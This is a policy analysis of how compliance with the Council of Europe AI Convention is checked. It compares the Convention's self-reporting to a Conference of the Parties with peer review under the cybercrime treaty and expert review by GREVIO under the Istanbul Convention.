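# Is self-reporting to a Conference of the Parties enough to enforce the Council of Europe AI Convention?

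## What the Convention requires and who checks

The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (the Convention) is the first legally binding international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI). It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Governments that join it commit to keeping activities across the life of an AI system, from design to retirement, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Convention relies mainly on self-reporting to check whether they do. Each government reports on its own actions to a Conference of the Parties, which consists of representatives of the governments that have joined.

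Doubts about this arrangement arose while the treaty was still a draft. Ævarsdóttir (2024) collected them in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* for the Parliamentary Assembly, the Council of Europe's body of national parliamentarians. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, an observer at the negotiations, complained that the draft lacked sufficiently robust and independent oversight, both at the Council of Europe and within each country.

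The Council of Europe is an intergovernmental organisation founded in 1949. It is not part of the European Union, although 27 of its 46 member states also belong to the EU, as the law firm Wiggin's *International Treaty on AI update* explains. Its decision-making body is the Committee of Ministers, in which every member government has a seat. The AI Convention has no court of its own to oversee it, unlike the Council's best-known treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights.

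That difference is roughly the difference between monitoring compliance and compelling it. Monitoring means finding out what a government has done and comparing it with what the government promised. Compelling means making the government change course, usually through a binding judgment or a penalty. "Enforcement" can mean either, but in this section it means monitoring, because the Convention's international mechanisms offer reports, discussion and advice. A signatory has signed the treaty but not ratified it (given formal consent to be bound), while a Party has ratified it and the treaty is in force for it.

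A government would report mostly on broad duties. Chapters II to VI of the treaty cover human rights and democratic processes, seven principles such as transparency and non-discrimination, remedies for victims, and the assessment of risks. A Party must usually "adopt or maintain" measures to these ends. According to the article-by-article explanatory report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), existing laws can meet this requirement as well as new ones, so a government could report full compliance without passing anything. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy regulator, warned in March 2024 that provisions this general would lead each country to apply the Convention differently. They also weaken self-reporting, because a reader has little to measure a government's report against.

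### The mechanism, step by step

Article 23 of the Convention creates the Conference of the Parties, whose only members are the Parties (Council of Europe, 2024). They must "consult periodically" to help the Convention work, including by identifying problems and looking at the effects of the declarations that Parties make when they join. They can recommend how to interpret and apply the Convention, discuss amendments, exchange information, help with the friendly settlement of disputes and hold public hearings. Their recommendations are not binding, but the Council of Europe's explanatory report describes them as a joint opinion that Parties should take into account in good faith.

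It is unclear who can call a meeting of the Conference, because the Convention and its explanatory report differ. Under Article 23(3), the Secretary General of the Council of Europe convenes the Conference whenever necessary, and must do so if a majority of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers requests it. Under paragraph 131 of the explanatory report, however, the Conference can "only" meet at the request of that majority or of the Committee of Ministers. On that reading, a Secretary General who saw a problem developing could not call a meeting until governments requested one.

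The treaty text should prevail over the explanatory report, which opens with a disclaimer that it is not an authoritative interpretation. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, treats the report as an important aid to reading the treaty, but an aid can hardly cancel a power that the text plainly grants. Still, a government that wanted fewer meetings could cite a paragraph of the report.

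The Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of the Convention's entry into force. Consensus means that there is no formal vote and no Party maintains an objection. Any Party, including one that wants to avoid scrutiny, can therefore block the rules under which the others will examine its report. According to the explanatory report, the rules must make the follow-up effective, but the treaty contains no fallback if the Parties miss the deadline.

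Under Article 24, each Party must submit a first report within two years of becoming a Party and further reports "periodically thereafter". The reports must describe what the Party has done to apply the Convention to public authorities and to deal with the risks from private companies. The Conference sets the format and process in its rules of procedure, which therefore determine whether governments answer a common questionnaire or write what they like, whether the public can read the reports, and whether anybody questions governments about them.

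Article 26 requires each Party to set up or designate at least one independent domestic body to oversee compliance. Under Article 29, Parties must seek to settle disputes with each other through negotiation or other peaceful means, which can include the Conference.

### What the text leaves out

Article 23 does not expressly give the Conference power to monitor or review how Parties carry out the Convention. Ævarsdóttir would have preferred an express power, but thought the powers to identify problems and make specific recommendations gave a sufficient legal basis for reviewing reports. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), which asked EU governments to approve ratification, goes further and states that the Conference "will monitor effective implementation", although the verb in the treaty is "facilitating". Ævarsdóttir's reading is reasonable, because it is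 hard to identify problems in a country without examining what the country does. But it is an inference, and a Party that disliked the examination could dispute it when the Conference drafts its rules.

The treaty also sets no fixed interval between reports, so "periodically" could mean every two years or every eight. It has no standing body of experts to read them. Under Article 23(6), the Conference may propose to the Committee of Ministers "appropriate ways to engage relevant expertise", so in effect governments must ask other governments for permission to consult experts. Campaign groups and human rights institutions may be invited to co-operate, but they have no right to submit a competing report. Ævarsdóttir proposed an extra article to involve national parliaments in the follow-up and let the Parliamentary Assembly review progress regularly, but the final treaty does not include it.

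There is no sanction for breaking the Convention either. Article 23(8) allows the Conference to restrict a Party's participation if that country has ceased to be a member of the Council of Europe because it seriously violated the organisation's founding statute, and a similar provision covers non-member states. A Party that merely ignored the AI Convention, or filed an empty report, would keep its seat at the Conference.

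Adding any of these later by formal amendment would be slow, because the Committee of Ministers must approve an amendment and then every Party must accept it before it takes effect.

### Private companies and the late arrival of reporting

Article 3 of the Convention treats the state and the private sector differently. A Party must apply the Convention to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a public service. For all other companies, Article 3(1)(b) obliges the Party to "address risks and impacts" in a manner that conforms with the treaty's purpose, and to declare how it will do so. It can apply Chapters II to VI to companies or take "other appropriate measures". Stoyanova finds the two choices hard to tell apart, because the explanatory report requires no new legislation for either and accepts even voluntary measures. The duty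 to address risks and impacts is binding, but each government decides how to meet it.

According to Stoyanova, the early drafts of 2022 and 2023 applied to AI activities whether a public or a private actor carried them out, but the negotiators dropped that wording in July 2023. By December they were considering three options, set out in the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Option A covers all AI activities with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Option B applies the Convention to public authorities and asks Parties only to take "appropriate steps" regarding private entities. Option C has a general scope but lets Parties address private-sector risks "progressively". The same draft lists articles on a Conference of the Parties, co-operation and national oversight, but none on reporting.

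Negotiators added the reporting duty, Article 24, in the last weeks as part of a compromise on companies. Some governments would not accept equal coverage of the public and private sectors, so the drafting group settled on a system of declarations, which Ævarsdóttir called "à la carte". In her account, Article 24 should count as "a compensation" for that compromise, because a government could choose its own approach to companies but would have to tell the others what it was doing. She expected reports and peer pressure to push reluctant governments along over time.

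Her account comes from someone close to the talks, but she was not in the drafting group where the deal took shape, because only potential Parties could attend. States' positions remain confidential, as the negotiating committee's secretariat confirmed to Stoyanova in April 2025. It is therefore possible to say what the negotiators traded, but much harder to document which states insisted on what.

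Article 24 reflects the bargain. It requires Parties to report on subparagraphs (a) and (b) of Article 3(1), which set out the public–private split, but does not mention the national security exemption in Article 3(2). A Party therefore has to explain how it deals with companies but not how it uses the security exemption, and Ævarsdóttir objected to this omission. Matters of national defence fall outside the Convention altogether.

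Three declarations are on record so far, and they differ in ways that will affect the reports. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces them in full:

- Norway declared when it signed in September 2024 that it "shall apply" the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI to private actors.
- Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" in May 2025 and did not name any.
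- The EU, on ratifying in May 2026, promised to apply Chapters II to VI to companies that market or use AI systems in the Union, and to do it through its own AI Act, the 2024 regulation on AI.

Other governments could check a Norwegian report against the Convention chapter by chapter. With Ukraine, they would first have to learn what its measures are and then argue about whether they are appropriate. The EU's report will probably mostly describe how the AI Act is being implemented. Readers could at least compare that report with a detailed law, but the EU wrote the law and can change it.

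The other 18 signatories have not yet declared anything, and each must do so by the time it ratifies. Parties may amend their declarations at any time. The drafters expected governments to extend their coverage of companies, but the text does not prevent them from reducing it.

### Who has joined

As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification. Fifteen signatories are Council of Europe member states, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway and Ukraine. The other six are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026, during a ministerial session in Chișinău. Nothing indicates a second ratification since then. As of mid-October, the last entry in the database's change log was Albania's signature of 15 June.

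The Convention enters into force once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU has ratified it but is not a member state, so at least four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states.

Until then there are no Parties in the full sense, no Conference and no duty to report. In the meantime, a committee of government representatives looks after the treaty. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) makes it "custodian" of the Convention, with the task of following and promoting signatures and ratifications. The Council of Europe's *Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET)* page still described the committee's role that way on 4 December 2026.

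### One Party for 27 countries

In 2025 the Commission proposed that the EU join the Convention without its member states, and EU governments kept that position. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the final decision of 21 April 2026, states that the Convention largely overlaps with the AI Act and other EU law. Under the EU treaties, only the Union can conclude an agreement that could affect common EU rules, so "only the Union should become a party".

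The Convention needs ratification by three Council of Europe member states. Unless EU governments change course, these must therefore come from the 19 members outside the EU, 15 of which have signed.

The effect on reporting is larger. Article 24 requires each Party to report, so the EU must submit one report where its 27 member states might each have had to submit their own, and the member states would not have to submit any. The European Commission expects to monitor implementation at Union level itself, and the Conference would learn about AI use by a welfare agency or police force in any member state only to the extent that the Union's report covered it.

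There are also fewer separate reviewers, because each EU country may send one representative to accompany the Commission, but only as part of a single delegation. If the Union gets the votes it wants, that delegation would take uniform positions. A delegate who thought another member state's record was poor would have no separate seat from which to say so. The EU side would not raise national security at all, because the Council of the European Union wants the Commission not to discuss it in the Conference.

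The EU will ask for 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. If all 20 of the other current signatories joined with one vote each, the EU would hold 27 of 47 votes. With only the minimum four partners, it would hold 27 of 31. The treaty does not specify how the Conference votes on recommendations, so the rules of procedure could require more than a simple majority or bar a Party from voting on its own report. Without either rule, the EU could defeat any recommendation about itself and pass one about any other Party. That fits poorly with the explanatory report, which says that the Conference will ensure "equal participation of all Parties" in decisions.

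The other Parties can refuse the EU its 27 votes, since the rules can only be adopted by consensus. Under the EU's decision, the Commission should then propose that the member states join alongside the Union. Each state that joined would become a Party and have to write a report, so the refusal could lead to up to 27 more reports. The Union would still keep its exclusive power over the subject and might well coordinate what the reports contain.

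All 27 EU governments keep some influence through their seats on the Committee of Ministers, which decides on amendments and can require the Secretary General to convene the Conference.

### A hypothetical timetable

Suppose, generously, that the fifth ratification arrives on 15 January 2027 and that three of the five come from Council of Europe member states. Under Article 30, the Convention would enter into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends.

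| Step | Rule | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth qualifying ratification | Article 30(3) | 15 January 2027 |
| Three months expire | Article 30(3) | 15 April 2027 |
| Entry into force for the first five Parties | Article 30(3) | 1 May 2027 |
| Deadline for rules of procedure | Article 23(4) | 1 May 2028 |
| Deadline for the first five reports | Article 24(1) | 1 May 2029 |

A country that ratified later would have a later deadline. If it ratified on 20 September 2028, it would become a Party on 1 January 2029 and could wait until 1 January 2031 to report.

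A Party may report before these deadlines, but the other governments might still receive no report until four years and eight months after the Convention opened for signature. The second round has no date until the Conference sets one. The deadline for the rules was a late addition to the text. Ævarsdóttir welcomed it because the first Parties will need an agreed format before they can write their reports. If the Conference takes its full twelve months, those Parties will have one year left to write them.

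## Review by other governments: the data protection and cybercrime treaties

The Convention's defenders trust peer review, in which government representatives assess another government's conduct. They can point to two older Council of Europe treaties, on data protection and cybercrime. Both leave follow-up to a committee of governments and have Parties well beyond Europe.

Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director for the information society and action against crime, said in 2024 that the Conference of the Parties could play a crucial role, because the committees for the data protection and cybercrime treaties had made those treaties "effective global benchmarks". But in comments that Ævarsdóttir quotes, he complained that the draft Convention fell short of expectations and said he had pushed for a stronger text on companies and national security.

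Ævarsdóttir also relied on peer pressure, in a fairly demanding form. She wanted the Conference to assess how every Party deals with companies, including Parties that choose "other appropriate measures". She also suggested the Conference could give examples of AI uses that governments should prohibit, since the treaty leaves each Party to decide which uses are incompatible with human rights.

### Would stricter review keep countries out?

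Another argument for a light mechanism is that more countries will join. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reports that the European Commission and many EU governments cared more about broad membership than an ambitious text during the negotiations. The United States, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom also pressed for flexibility. Hoxtell suggests that detailed disclosure could be one of the treaty's most useful products, but that strict disclosure requirements could deter countries that have not yet ratified.

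*Anchoring Global AI Governance* (2026), Hoxtell's GPPi policy brief for an EU audience, repeats the warning about deterrence. It still recommends that the EU push for published reports, published assessments by the Conference and a process for reviewing what each country has done.

The deterrence argument is a prediction, and the AI Convention itself provides little evidence to test it. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) records that Canada, Israel and Moldova said in April 2026 that they were working to speed up ratification. But Hoxtell thinks the United States, which won most of the flexibility on companies, is highly unlikely to ratify under the Trump administration. The cybercrime treaty is a better test because its committee publishes an assessment of each Party.

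### How the cybercrime committee works

The Convention on Cybercrime, often called the Budapest Convention, requires its Parties to give their authorities powers to collect electronic evidence. It has no monitoring mechanism, as Europe Watchdog's *Fight against Cybercrime* points out. Article 46 only requires the Parties to consult periodically, and its wording is almost the same as that of Article 23 of the AI Convention.

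The Cybercrime Convention Committee built a system of country assessments from that wording. This strongly supports Ævarsdóttir's view that the AI Conference can review reports without an express power to do so. The Conference has a stronger basis for review than the Committee, because the AI Convention adds a duty to report and a power to make recommendations. A Council of Europe leaflet already describes the Conference's job as determining how far Parties are implementing the treaty.

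The system developed slowly. The committee held its first plenary in March 2006, according to the Council of Europe's *T-CY Plenaries* page, and adopted its rules of procedure in December 2013. The AI Conference has twelve months to adopt its own rules.

Under the current version, the Council of Europe's *T-CY Rules of Procedure* (2026), an assessment goes like this:

1. The committee chooses which provisions of the treaty to assess.
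2. Its Bureau, a small group of elected delegates, drafts a questionnaire with the secretariat. The members comment on it and adopt it.
3. Each government collects answers from its own authorities and replies.
4. The Bureau and secretariat draft a report, which the governments comment on and review in plenary.
5. The committee adopts the final report unanimously. It can address recommendations to a particular country, whose delegation does not vote on that part.
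6. The committee reviews progress within 18 months.

If the AI Conference copied the voting rule, the EU could not protect its own report with the 27 votes it hopes to get. But unanimity would give every other government a veto, so a country would need only one ally to block a criticism.

The cybercrime committee meets in closed session. Its permanent observers are governments, Council of Europe bodies and international organisations such as Interpol, and none are campaign groups. It can invite other participants to particular meetings, and it publishes the documents it adopts. In June 2026, the day before its plenary, it consulted civil society and service providers about one of the treaty's protocols. The plenary drew about 241 representatives of 67 Parties, 16 observer states and a few organisations, according to the Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention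 Committee* (2026).

### Five years on one article

The committee's latest review round covers Article 19, on searching computers and seizing the data in them. The Council of Europe's *Assessing Article 19 Budapest Convention on the search and seizure* (2024) gives the results and the date of each country's reply. The draft questionnaire in the Council of Europe's *Assessment of the search and seizure of stored computer data* (2025) gives the follow-up dates.

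| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | The committee chooses Article 19 |
| December 2022 | The secretariat sends out the questionnaire |
| 1 March 2023 | Deadline for replies, which 15 Parties meet |
| December 2023 | The plenary discusses a draft based on 40 Parties' replies |
| December 2024 | The committee adopts the final report, covering 74 of 75 Parties |
| 30 June 2026 | Deadline for replies on follow-up |
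| Mid-2027 | The committee is due to consider the full follow-up report |

The replies eventually came after persistent follow-up. The United Kingdom sent its answers in June 2024, fifteen months late, and Tunisia was the only Party whose answers were too incomplete to assess. Getting 74 governments to explain their law on the same points in a public document is an achievement.

It is also very slow. By mid-2027 the committee will have spent five years on a single article. The follow-up is late under the committee's rules, since the 18-month deadline passed in mid-June 2026, before the governments' replies were due. Reports under the AI Convention will cover far more than one article, so the Conference will have to choose between examining a few provisions thoroughly and all of them superficially.

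The assessment found faults and named the countries concerned. Cyprus, Greece and Romania had not implemented the power to compel someone who understands a computer system to help investigators search it. The committee called changes to national law on this point "urgent". Most Parties could not clearly show that they had the power to delete, or block access to, illegal data on a computer they had searched.

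The committee was much less critical about human rights. Article 19(5) makes the search powers subject to Article 14, on the range of crimes the powers must cover, and Article 15, on safeguards for the people affected. The committee rated 70 of the 74 Parties as in line with Article 19(5) and marked down none for weak safeguards. It rated Albania, Andorra, Israel and Latvia as only partially in line, in each case because their search powers covered too few crimes. It advised Latvia, for example, to consider extending its powers to more offences.

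The assessment gives little reason to believe that all 74 countries have adequate safeguards, though they may. Panama told the committee that its law had no express safeguards for these searches, although the general controls of its criminal procedure applied. According to Peru's entry, the country's answer on safeguards did not specifically address digital evidence. The committee rated both countries as in line. The general controls may be good enough in practice, but the committee worked from governments' own descriptions of their laws, and its procedure has no step for visiting a country or collecting evidence from critics.

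Review under the cybercrime treaty is a seriously flawed precedent for the AI Convention, because that treaty is mostly about helping investigators and the Convention is mostly about protecting people. Governments have a selfish reason to care about each other's police powers, since a gap in Romanian law can hold up a French investigation. France gains much less by complaining about how a Romanian welfare agency uses an algorithm on Romanian claimants, and doing so could prompt awkward questions about French agencies.

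It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement in national laws comes from peer pressure. The committee reports that a considerable number of Parties adopted suitable laws on search and seizure after help from Council of Europe training and law-reform projects. The treaty has influenced countries that the committee does not assess, too. CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws* reports that about 85 percent of states have drawn on it for their own legislation, which fits Kleijssen's description of a global benchmark. But that figure doesn't show how many of those states do what the treaty requires, since a country can copy its wording without complying.

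The cybercrime treaty's record is more encouraging for people who want a strict review. Seven states became Parties while the Article 19 round was under way, so the prospect of a published assessment did not deter them. Joining also gave them practical benefits, including a network of contact points for urgent requests to other countries' authorities. The AI Convention offers no comparable benefit, so governments may accept less scrutiny under it.

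### The data protection committee

Kleijssen's other example is a weaker precedent for peer review. Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty, has 55 Parties, and some twenty other states regularly take part in its committee's work, by Kleijssen's count. But the committee is a consultative body that gives opinions and guidance on how to apply the treaty, and the treaty's original text does not set up regular country-by-country assessments. The treaty may well have become a benchmark because its rules were useful and its committee explained them well.

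When governments modernised the treaty in 2018, they went beyond consultation. The updated version, Convention 108+, makes the committee responsible for reviewing how Parties implement the treaty and for recommending measures when a Party falls short. Each Party must also let the committee evaluate whether the Party's own measures work. Ævarsdóttir finds no such express powers in the AI Convention.

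In early 2025, more than six years after it opened for signature, Convention 108+ still lacked the 38 ratifications it needed to enter into force. The old committee's long record is therefore little evidence of how well governments would carry out the new reviews.

### Research on reports to the United Nations

The main statistical evidence for self-reporting comes from United Nations human rights treaties. Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons argue in *The Proof Is in the Process* (2020) that repeated rounds of reporting help improve governments' human rights practices, because officials learn from preparing and defending reports and people at home use the process to press for change. One difficulty for such research is that governments that report diligently may already have been willing to improve.

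A bigger difficulty in applying the research to the AI Convention is that committees of independent experts, not other governments, review the UN reports and question the governments that wrote them. Campaign groups can also send those experts their own "shadow reports". Even if this combination works, that doesn't show that a government's report would work without the experts and campaigners. The research supports having governments report to critical reviewers, which the AI Convention does not guarantee.

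### Who gets into the room

Governments reviewing a report could make up for some of this by listening to outside groups, but they also decide which groups to admit. The Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), which looks after the AI Convention, first met in April 2026, and Türkiye has already objected to giving observer status to one organisation, the International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH).

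According to the Council of Europe's draft report of the meeting, the committee unanimously accepted the objection on 16 April and closed the matter. The next day the Netherlands moved to reopen it. The members could not agree unanimously on whether to refer the question to the Committee of Ministers, so they postponed that decision until 8 June. The draft gives no reason for Türkiye's objection and lists INACH's admission as pending.

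The dispute should not be exaggerated, since CDNET admitted 34 other organisations, including the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, which had criticised the draft Convention's weak oversight. But a single government was able to keep an organisation waiting for months, and it could do the same to a group with damaging information about that government's use of AI.

The Conference of the Parties can choose a better threshold, because CDNET's rules will not bind it. The cybercrime committee, for example, can amend its rules, including its list of observers, by a two-thirds majority. A similar rule for admitting campaign groups would prevent a single government from keeping one out.

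Governments may find it harder to agree on such a rule than to draft it. The UN's new cybercrime treaty gained 72 signatories in Hanoi in October 2025. Ian Tennant reports that months of informal talks on its procedures have since ended in deadlock over the participation of nongovernmental groups. The AI Convention's Conference of the Parties will have to settle the same question by consensus.

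## Review by independent experts: GREVIO and the Istanbul Convention

Governments that review each other also decide how much outside criticism they hear. Under the Istanbul Convention, the Council of Europe's 2011 treaty on violence against women and domestic violence, a group of independent experts called GREVIO makes much of that decision. GREVIO reads other sources as well as the report from the government under review.

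### How a GREVIO review works

Governments choose the experts but cannot instruct them. Under Article 66 of the Istanbul Convention, the Parties nominate candidates, and the Committee of the Parties, which consists of government representatives, elects between 10 and 15 of them for four years, renewable once. No two members may come from the same country, and they sit "in their individual capacity". A government could still nominate somebody sympathetic to it, but that person would be only one of at least ten members. GREVIO also adopts its own rules of procedure, so no government can delay them, as any Party could in the AI Convention's Conference.

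A review begins with self-reporting. GREVIO sends the government a questionnaire, and Article 68 obliges the government to answer it and any later requests for information. GREVIO also gathers evidence from campaign groups, national human rights institutions and other international bodies. According to the Council of Europe's *Steps in evaluation procedures*, the state's report normally goes online, while GREVIO keeps campaign groups' submissions confidential unless the groups ask it not to and it agrees.

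Two members then visit the country, usually for five days, with one or two staff. They meet officials, police officers, prosecutors, judges, health workers and campaigners, and may visit shelters, police stations and hospitals. Under the treaty, visits are a fallback for when GREVIO lacks information, but GREVIO has made them routine. The cybercrime committee has similarly interpreted its own treaty broadly.

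GREVIO sends its draft report to the government, which has about two months to comment. After adopting the final version, GREVIO gives the government roughly another month to make remarks and then publishes them with the report. The government can dispute the findings but cannot stop publication. The timetable allows 18 months from questionnaire to publication.

Other governments can then turn GREVIO's findings into recommendations through the Committee of the Parties, as they have done since 2018. The country under review has three years to carry them out and report back. Under Article 70, its government must also send GREVIO's report to the national parliament. The Istanbul system therefore combines expert review, which establishes what is happening, with peer review, through which other governments add political pressure.

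GREVIO can also act between rounds. If it receives reliable information about a problem that needs immediate attention to prevent or limit serious violations, it can demand a special report from the government and appoint members to conduct an inquiry. They need the government's consent to visit the country.

GREVIO's reviews depend little on the government's account. For its latest review of the Netherlands, for example, GREVIO used the state report, a five-day visit and submissions from Amnesty International, the national network of women's shelters, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and several other groups. These groups could point out problems that officials had left out of the state report.

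More recently, GREVIO published its first evaluation of Ukraine on 4 September 2026. The Council of Europe's announcement, *Ukraine* (2026), praises measures to protect women and acknowledges the difficulties that Russia's war has created. Before the review, Mann and Buhaiets's *Guidelines on reporting for GREVIO baseline evaluations* advised Ukrainian officials on collecting answers from national and local bodies.

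Ukraine's declaration under the AI Convention did not name its measures for private companies. A body like GREVIO could ask what they were, and Ukraine would have to answer.

The EU has also accepted this kind of scrutiny. It is a Party to the Istanbul Convention, and GREVIO has begun evaluating the EU, according to a Commission paper of April 2025 reproduced by EU Monitor. The EU could therefore hardly object in principle to independent experts reviewing its report on AI.

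### Denmark's rape law

Article 36 of the Istanbul Convention requires Parties to criminalise sexual acts without consent. Many European countries used to define rape by force or threats, which left out victims who froze or did not resist. In its first report on Denmark, in 2017, GREVIO urged the government to base its law on consent. Denmark's consent-based law took effect in January 2021.

In its follow-up report, as FinChannel summarises it, GREVIO credited Denmark with the new definition, new offences of stalking and psychological violence, and a substantial increase in funding. It also found that Denmark still gave too little attention to the gendered nature of this violence, a criticism that a government reporting on itself might have left out.

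The order of events suggests that GREVIO helped, but Denmark might have changed its law anyway, since other European countries were making the same change. Sweden had already adopted a consent-based law in 2018. The #MeToo movement had made violence against women a much more visible political issue, according to a draft resolution of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2026). The Parliament Magazine's *Europe is moving toward 'only yes means yes.' Will the EU?* reports that 18 EU countries adopted consent-based definitions between 2011 and 2025, most of them in the last five years of that period.

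Politicians also give mixed reasons. Estonia's justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, told ERR News that a consent bill would bring the country into line with the treaty, but that this was not the only reason for it (*Istanbul Convention has a clear effect on Estonian legislation*). France changed its law in 2025, and Strasbourg Observers (2026) credits both GREVIO and the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind governments.

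GREVIO's most plausible contribution in Denmark was to give people who already wanted reform an authoritative finding to quote, and then to check whether the reform had happened. This is a modest role, but a government's own report could not easily fill it.

### What evaluators have found

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) listed six EU countries that had not ratified the Istanbul Convention, and none of them had changed its rape law. Comparing them with countries that ratified may not isolate the treaty's effect, because governments willing to ratify may already have been more willing to reform.

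The most thorough evaluation supports that suspicion. Massey, Siegel and Poni (2022), in *Evaluation of the Council of Europe's Work under the Sub-programme*, found that countries tended to ratify when their governments were already somewhat committed to what the treaty requires. According to a Council of Europe summary (2022), the study drew on 158 interviews, 530 documents, five case studies and a comparison of 15 countries. The Council's own oversight directorate commissioned it, so the evaluators were assessing their client's work.

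They concluded that signing and ratifying the treaty had clearly sped up legal reform. They could also identify GREVIO's influence on new laws, but thought it was too early to judge the full extent. At that point GREVIO had adopted only 20 country reports, and nobody had the data to properly compare how far each country's law had changed.

Practice changed more slowly than law, partly because governments did not fund the changes. Massey and colleagues concluded that the new standards had made a great difference for many survivors, but found no sign of a significant effect on statistics for violence against women. So there is reasonably good evidence that GREVIO exposes gaps in the law, suggestive evidence that it helps close them, and weak evidence that it reduces violence.

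GREVIO cannot compel anything either, because neither its findings nor the recommendations that governments base on them are binding. The process is also slow, with 18 months for the review and three years to respond. In those four and a half years, a welfare agency could buy an AI system, abandon it and buy another.

A Party can escape GREVIO's review by leaving the Istanbul Convention. Article 80 requires only a notification and a wait of a little over three months. Türkiye, the first country to ratify the treaty, gave notice in March 2021 and left on 1 July. GREVIO had published a critical report on Türkiye in 2018, but the Turkish government's public complaint was that campaigners were using the treaty to normalise homosexuality.

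That fits what Massey and colleagues found elsewhere. Opponents of ratification mostly attacked the treaty's use of the word "gender" and its supposed threat to traditional families, while governments weighed the electoral and geopolitical risks. Expert monitoring was not among the main obstacles the evaluators identified. This weakens the argument that strict review deters countries from joining, at least in Europe. The evidence applies less to Japan or Canada, which have signed the AI Convention but are not used to inspection by Council of Europe experts.

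### Who asked for expert review of AI

There was demand for stronger monitoring of the AI Convention, but not quite for another GREVIO. In December 2021, CAHAI, the treaty's preparatory committee, proposed a "committee of the parties" to support implementation, using the standard provisions of other Council of Europe treaties (Council of Europe, 2021). It did not propose a group of independent experts at European level.

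The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI) and Equinet, a network of national equality bodies, went further in 2023. The *Joint ENNHRI-Equinet Statement to the Council of Europe Committee on Artificial Intelligence* called for a mechanism with the power "to monitor and report on compliance". Citing CAHAI, the two networks asked for a Committee of the Parties, advised by a standing subgroup of human rights bodies, AI researchers, developers and campaigners.

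Under this plan, representatives of governments or national supervisory authorities would have sat on the committee, and outside experts would have advised it. GREVIO's experts, by contrast, write the report. ENNHRI and Equinet took some of their proposals from Convention 108+, the modernised data protection treaty, and did not mention GREVIO.

They also objected to the name "Conference of the Parties", though the name matters less than the powers. *Evaluation of the Council of Europe's Monitoring Mechanisms* (Berrih and de Perthuis de Laillevault, 2022) lists the Conference of the Parties to the Council's money-laundering treaty as a monitoring body.

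Successive texts added to the Conference's functions without creating an expert body:

| Text | Follow-up body | Reports by Parties | Outside expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAHAI paper, December 2021 | "Committee of the parties" | Not mentioned | No expert body |
| Draft, July 2023 | Conference of the Parties | No duty | No provision |
| Draft, December 2023 | Conference, with a possible power to make recommendations | No duty | Conference may propose ways to engage experts (not yet agreed) |
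| Final text, 2024 | Conference, with that power | First report within two years | Conference may propose ways to engage experts |

The July version is the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). By December the negotiators had asked the secretariat to draft a paragraph on expertise, which appears in square brackets in the text the Council of Europe published that month. None of these texts contains a GREVIO-style body, so the late compromise that produced the reporting duty did not remove one.

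Ævarsdóttir, the Parliamentary Assembly's rapporteur, came closest to explicitly appealing to the Istanbul model. She used Article 70 of the Istanbul Convention as the basis for her proposed article on parliamentary involvement, but left out the part that requires governments to send GREVIO's reports to their parliaments. The AI Convention would have had no such reports, so national parliamentarians would have taken part in the process but might have had little to read except their own government's account.

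The civil society group ECNL also criticised the final treaty's enforceability. In *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted* (2024), it complained of vague obligations and ignored proposals, but it did not call for expert monitoring. Since none of these critics proposed a GREVIO-style body, the case for one has to rest on how GREVIO performs.

### Would it work for AI?

The most concrete objection to expert review is the lack of money. Berrih and de Perthuis de Laillevault found that the Council of Europe kept creating monitoring bodies while holding their budgets at "zero growth", and that some relied on overworked members and staff. Massey and colleagues judged GREVIO's secretariat under-resourced. Without additional funding, a new group of AI experts would either do its job badly or take staff from other bodies.

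Overlap with other bodies is a weaker objection. AI already concerns data protection authorities, equality bodies and the EU's own regulators, and several Council of Europe bodies could also claim a role. But Berrih and de Perthuis de Laillevault found no general duplication among the existing bodies, because they co-ordinated and understood each other's mandates. The Istanbul Convention addresses overlap by requiring GREVIO to take account of information that other international bodies already have.

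The breadth of the subject is harder to deal with. The explanatory report to the AI Convention mentions welfare payments, credit checks, recruitment, criminal justice, border control and targeted advertising, among other uses. Fifteen people could not know all of these well. Some of them would also need to understand how AI systems work, and technology companies compete to hire people who do.

GREVIO's methods offer a partial answer. After a first general evaluation, it selects particular provisions for each round, and it can bring outside specialists on visits. A similar group for AI could spend one round on welfare agencies and the next on police forces. Most of its work would involve checking whether a country's laws, records and complaint systems function, which takes more knowledge of public administration than of machine learning. The group would struggle when a government relied on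 a company's confidential claims about its product, but the diplomats at the Conference would struggle at least as much.

### How experts could still be added

Formal amendment is the least promising route, because a single Party could block it. A protocol, a separate treaty attached to the Convention, would avoid that veto by letting willing Parties accept expert visits and published reports without waiting for the rest. Ævarsdóttir expected other instruments to supplement the Convention, although she was thinking of rules for particular sectors. But the governments most in need of review would be the least likely to sign. And because the EU has joined the Convention on behalf of its 27 members, it would probably have to decide for all of them whether to sign the protocol.

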